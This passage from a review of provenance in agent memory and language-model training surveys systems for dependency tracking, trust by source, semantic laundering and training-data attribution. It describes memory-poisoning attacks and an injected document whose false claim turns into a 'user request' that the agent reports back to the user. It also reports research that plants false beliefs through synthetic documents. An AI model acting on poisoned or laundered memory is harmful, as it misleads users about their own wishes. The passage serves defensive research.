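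Many memory systems for language-model agents lose the reasons for beliefs, much as people do. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, compare eleven designs. By their account, one popular system loses the history of a fact when it updates it, another deletes the original messages after processing them, and a third keeps rewriting a log until nothing connects an entry to its source. Zhu and Wu have an interest in the comparison because they work for the company behind a rival system. That system stores each item's origin, its time and a pointer to its evidence, and an answer may cite only items that the model has opened. This rule prevents invented citations, though a model must still judge whether the cited item supports the answer.

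Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, show that an agent can make a mistake by relying on its memory even when every stored record was true at the time. Their agents publish software packages, datasets and similar objects, but must not publish any that would fail a verification check. Checks cost money, so an agent remembers past results. In one case, a library passes because the model it uses passed, and that model passed because its signing key was valid. Twenty-two sessions later, a notice announces that the key has been revoked, but does not mention the library. When the user asks to publish the library, the agent finds the old pass in memory and publishes the library.

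A better reader cannot solve this if it gets only a few retrieved records. Suppose two memories differ only in whether the key has failed, and the agent retrieves nothing about the key from either. It then has the same information in both cases but should publish in only one. Agents with a memory of separate facts published 645 of the 657 such objects that they decided on from memory alone.

The remedy, called Tether, adds a field to each stored verdict that lists the exact versions of the objects it depends on. The program fills in this field when it records the verdict, because the dependencies are available then. Before showing a verdict to the agent, the program follows these links through the whole memory. If anything along the chain has failed or has a newer version, the program marks the verdict as unsettled. The agent then has to check it again, since losing support does not make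 a claim false, as in Doyle's system.

When the conversation stated the dependencies alongside the verdicts, agents with Tether published 0.3% of the objects that had failed because of something further up the chain, compared with 62% for agents with separate facts. Agents that could see the whole memory at once still published 25%. Tether also needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. Discarding every verdict after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

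Tether's advantage depends on recording the links, and in these favourable conditions it recorded 99.8% of them. When the dependencies came up in different sessions from the verdicts, unsafe publications rose to between 9.4% and 22.1% because, as with learner B, the program couldn't follow links that hadn't been recorded.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, place their system in the tradition of Doyle's. Their system replaces Doyle's labels "in" and "out" with four states: active, needing verification, historical only, and superseded. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the old address becomes superseded, and a conclusion that relied on it needs verification. The system keeps the old text because it is still the right answer to where the user used to live. A memory that resembles the old address but doesn't depend on it stays active.

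The evidence for this cascade is weaker than the evidence for Tether. On 300 questions, removing the cascade increased wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers supplied the initial dependency links by hand, and every test case had the same two-step chain. They acknowledge that, as a result, the tests of how states spread mainly confirm that the program works as designed.

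### Limiting trust by source

Knowing the source also helps a program decide how much weight to give new information. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tested a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it by Bayes' theorem. On part of a standard set of conversations, the Bayesian memory did no better than overwriting the old value with the latest one, because the conversations rarely contained unreliable contradictions. On a test designed to include such contradictions, it scored 100 once it had an estimate of each statement's reliability, compared with 67 for overwriting and 90 for a language model reading the raw memory.

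Singh had estimated reliability from the wording, such as whether a statement sounded hesitant. This makes the memory easy to deceive, since a false statement in confident language received a reliability of 0.96. The proposed correction is to score the source and the wording separately and use the lower score:

trust = min(trust in the source, trust suggested by the wording)

Hesitant wording can then reduce trust in a good source, but confident wording can't raise trust in a bad one. Attacks that flooded the memory with false statements never succeeded under this rule and always succeeded against simpler memories.

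Repetition can still mislead a program that limits its trust in a source. If the program gives an untrusted source a likelihood ratio of just 1.1 but counts 50 copies of a claim separately, the odds rise by a factor of 117. The program must therefore recognise copies. It must also apply the same low trust whenever a trusted component summarises or rephrases untrusted material. Singh calls this *taint-tracking* and describes what it would require, but did not build it.

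### When a system's output returns as an observation

Without taint-tracking, a claim can gain credibility by passing through another part of the system. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) call this *semantic laundering* in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. After a weakly supported claim crosses a trusted interface, the system treats it as strong evidence, even though no new observation or valid inference has been added.

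In the main example, an agent asks a "risk expert" tool, which is another language model, to assess a task. The tool answers "High risk". The agent's software files this answer as a tool result, in the same format as a database reading. The agent's model then treats the other model's opinion as a fact about the world. Something similar happens when one agent approves another's analysis and the software stores the approval as evidence for the analysis.

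Romanchuk and Bondar propose sorting tools into three classes. *Observers*, such as sensors and databases, report on the world. *Computations*, such as sorting a list, derive results from observations by reliable rules. *Generators*, such as language models, produce new claims, which the software should not count as observations. If it does, and those claims help decide what the agent may assert, the agent can certify its own conclusions. They argue that a better model would not remove this circularity, because the fault is in how the software classifies the claims.

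This is a position paper without experiments, and its rule is too strict in one respect. A second model's opinion can be evidence if the model is more likely to approve of true claims than false ones. Suppose it approves 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones. Its approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1.125 and should raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.53. If the software records the approval as a reading from an instrument that is right 90% of the time, the credence rises to 0.9. Laundering causes the excess over 0.53. A more reliable second model would reduce this error, although the label would still be wrong. A generator's output can also earn full standing by passing a check, such as when Lean checks a proof that a language model wrote.

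Labelling a claim with its immediate source may not prevent laundering, in which the claim comes to look better supported than it is. He and Yu describe an agent that reads a document claiming that the user prefers to share data publicly. When the agent later condenses its memories, the claim becomes part of the user's profile, and the agent tells the user that this was their own request. He and Yu's system records whether each item is an observation, someone's report, an interpretation or a guess, and it forbids turning a guess into an observation. In 24 cases that they wrote by hand, the system blocked all 19 unsupported statements and allowed all five supported ones. A simpler rule based on source labels allowed 18 of the 19 unsupported statements. The relevant claims were already identified in these cases, so the results test the rules themselves and do not show how well a language model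 would apply them to ordinary conversation.

### Tracing a network's beliefs to its training data

These records concern what an agent stores outside its language model. Training changes billions of numbers inside the model slightly in response to each batch of text, and the finished model contains no record of which texts produced which changes. *Training-data attribution* is an attempt to reconstruct some of that history afterwards.

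The most direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare the results, but this is far too expensive to repeat for every document. *Influence functions* estimate the effect from a single trained model. For a training example *z* and a question *q*, the usual score is:

influence of *z* on *q* = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L measures the model's error, and ∇L is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would increase that error fastest. If this direction is similar for *z* and *q*, learning from *z* should also reduce the error on *q*. H, the Hessian matrix, corrects for how the error curves as the parameters change. Nobody can compute H⁻¹ exactly for a large model, so every practical method approximates it. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which is usually false.

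Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied such a method to a model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The method was better than the alternatives at finding examples that affected the model's answers, but an ordinary text search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. Many influential examples did not contain the fact and instead made a type of answer or a familiar name more likely. The influential examples and those that stated the fact overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text.

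In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked such methods against models they had trained themselves. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts. The full model learned 20.5% of the facts that appeared often enough in its data to be learnable, and removing the supporting sentences lowered this share by only 3.2 percentage points. They then focused on 261 facts that only the full model had learned, since these seemed to depend on the missing sentences.

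Even for these facts, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were ones the researchers were looking for. With one method, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The methods did better with grammar, reaching up to 86% for one construction. The models were small and used an old design, so current ones may rely more on sentences that state the fact.

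If these rankings are accurate, they show that something can cause a belief without being a good reason for it. The fragment about Buenos Aires may make a model more likely to name that city when asked anything about Argentina. A model that names the right capital only for this reason is like the tourist who guessed the time of the last train.

The rankings may also be wrong. *MAGIC* (2025) reports near-optimal estimates of the effect of adding or removing training data, but Sindlinger and colleagues left this newer method out because it is hard to apply to many questions at once. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting data. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues discuss an experiment on toxic language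 in which removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. They also warn that an explanation people find understandable may not be what the model depended on.

A simpler approach searches the training data for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens. A match proves that a phrase was in the data, but not that the model learned it there. Rewording can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when variables in the code were renamed, its system could still match short passages but often failed to rank the true source of longer ones first.

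### Whether training discounts unreliable sources

A network that keeps no record of its sources could still have taken their reliability into account during training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using invented names for 4,000 famous people. They first trained a model on definitions linking the invented names to the real people, mixed with questions and answers about those people. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did.

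They then trained the model on new definitions with the same tags but no questions. It absorbed more from definitions with the reliable tag, a preference it could only have learned from the earlier training. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it grew with model size. But when they asked the model directly whom a name stood for, it did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. They could not explain this. On that test, at least, the model seems to have learned to distrust the unreliable tag more clearly than it learned to trust the reliable one.

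A track record can therefore affect what a model learns, but a warning may not. In appendices to their study of belief depth, Slocum and colleagues added a notice to each invented document identifying it as synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false claims. The notices weakened belief only in claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The model still believed the more plausible claims about as much as it did without the notices, even though it could recognise the documents as false when asked to judge them.

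Other signs of unreliability mattered little too. Whether the documents quoted famous experts, fictional ones or nobody made almost no difference. The original Llama model rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written, yet still learned from them. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing the technique did not protect the model either.

The beliefs did not form when the researchers trained the model on conversations with an instruction stating that the facts were false and that the model must pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training had changed the model's role-play rather than its beliefs. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents.

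The two studies are compatible if models learn which sources to discount from how well those sources predict other text, and do not automatically act on what a warning means. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags had a record of predicting answers well or badly, while the warnings had no such record. Neither study tested this explanation directly. If it is right, training a model on many falsehoods marked as false, together with the corresponding truths, might teach it to discount statements marked as false.

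Models can take account of sources in a prompt, but they do so unevenly. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models facing contradictory texts preferred reputable sources, though repetition also influenced their choices. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise two texts while ignoring the less reliable one. When the reliable text came from Reuters and the other from an unknown source, the unreliable text still affected 43.1% of Llama 3.3's summaries and 24.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

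*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested a purer case, in which two models answered multiple-choice questions after learning what an independent predictor had chosen and how often it was right. With four options, the choice of a predictor that is right 25% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random carries no information (a likelihood ratio of 1). A predictor that is never right rules out whatever option it picks. Both models nevertheless moved substantially towards the predictor's choice in both cases, failing to use the correct description of the source they had been given.

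### Judging the source

Even a complete record would not show whether a belief is justified, because it lists sources without establishing how reliable they are. He and Yu acknowledge this limit in their own system. A message may be false even if the system has confirmed who sent it and that it meets the system's standard of support, and an unsupported claim may be true. They use "supported" to mean only that a claim satisfies a chosen policy about evidence.

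The same record can justify very different credences, depending on how reliable the sources are. Suppose a claim starts at a credence of 0.5 and three independent reports support it. If each source is right 70% of the time, the credence should rise to 0.93. If each is right half the time, it should stay at 0.5, and if each is right 30% of the time, it should fall to 0.07.

To use a record of where a belief came from, a system must estimate how reliable each source is and then weight it accordingly. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, with separating failures of estimation from failures of weighting. The paper also notes that one score per source is too crude because reliability depends on the claim. For example, a newspaper may be excellent on elections but poor on medicine.

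Evidence about a source's reliability comes from other beliefs, which have their own sources. Galileo's critics knew that his claims about the Moon came from his telescope, but they doubted the telescope. A fuller record of his observations would not have settled that doubt. They needed another way to find out what was on the Moon.
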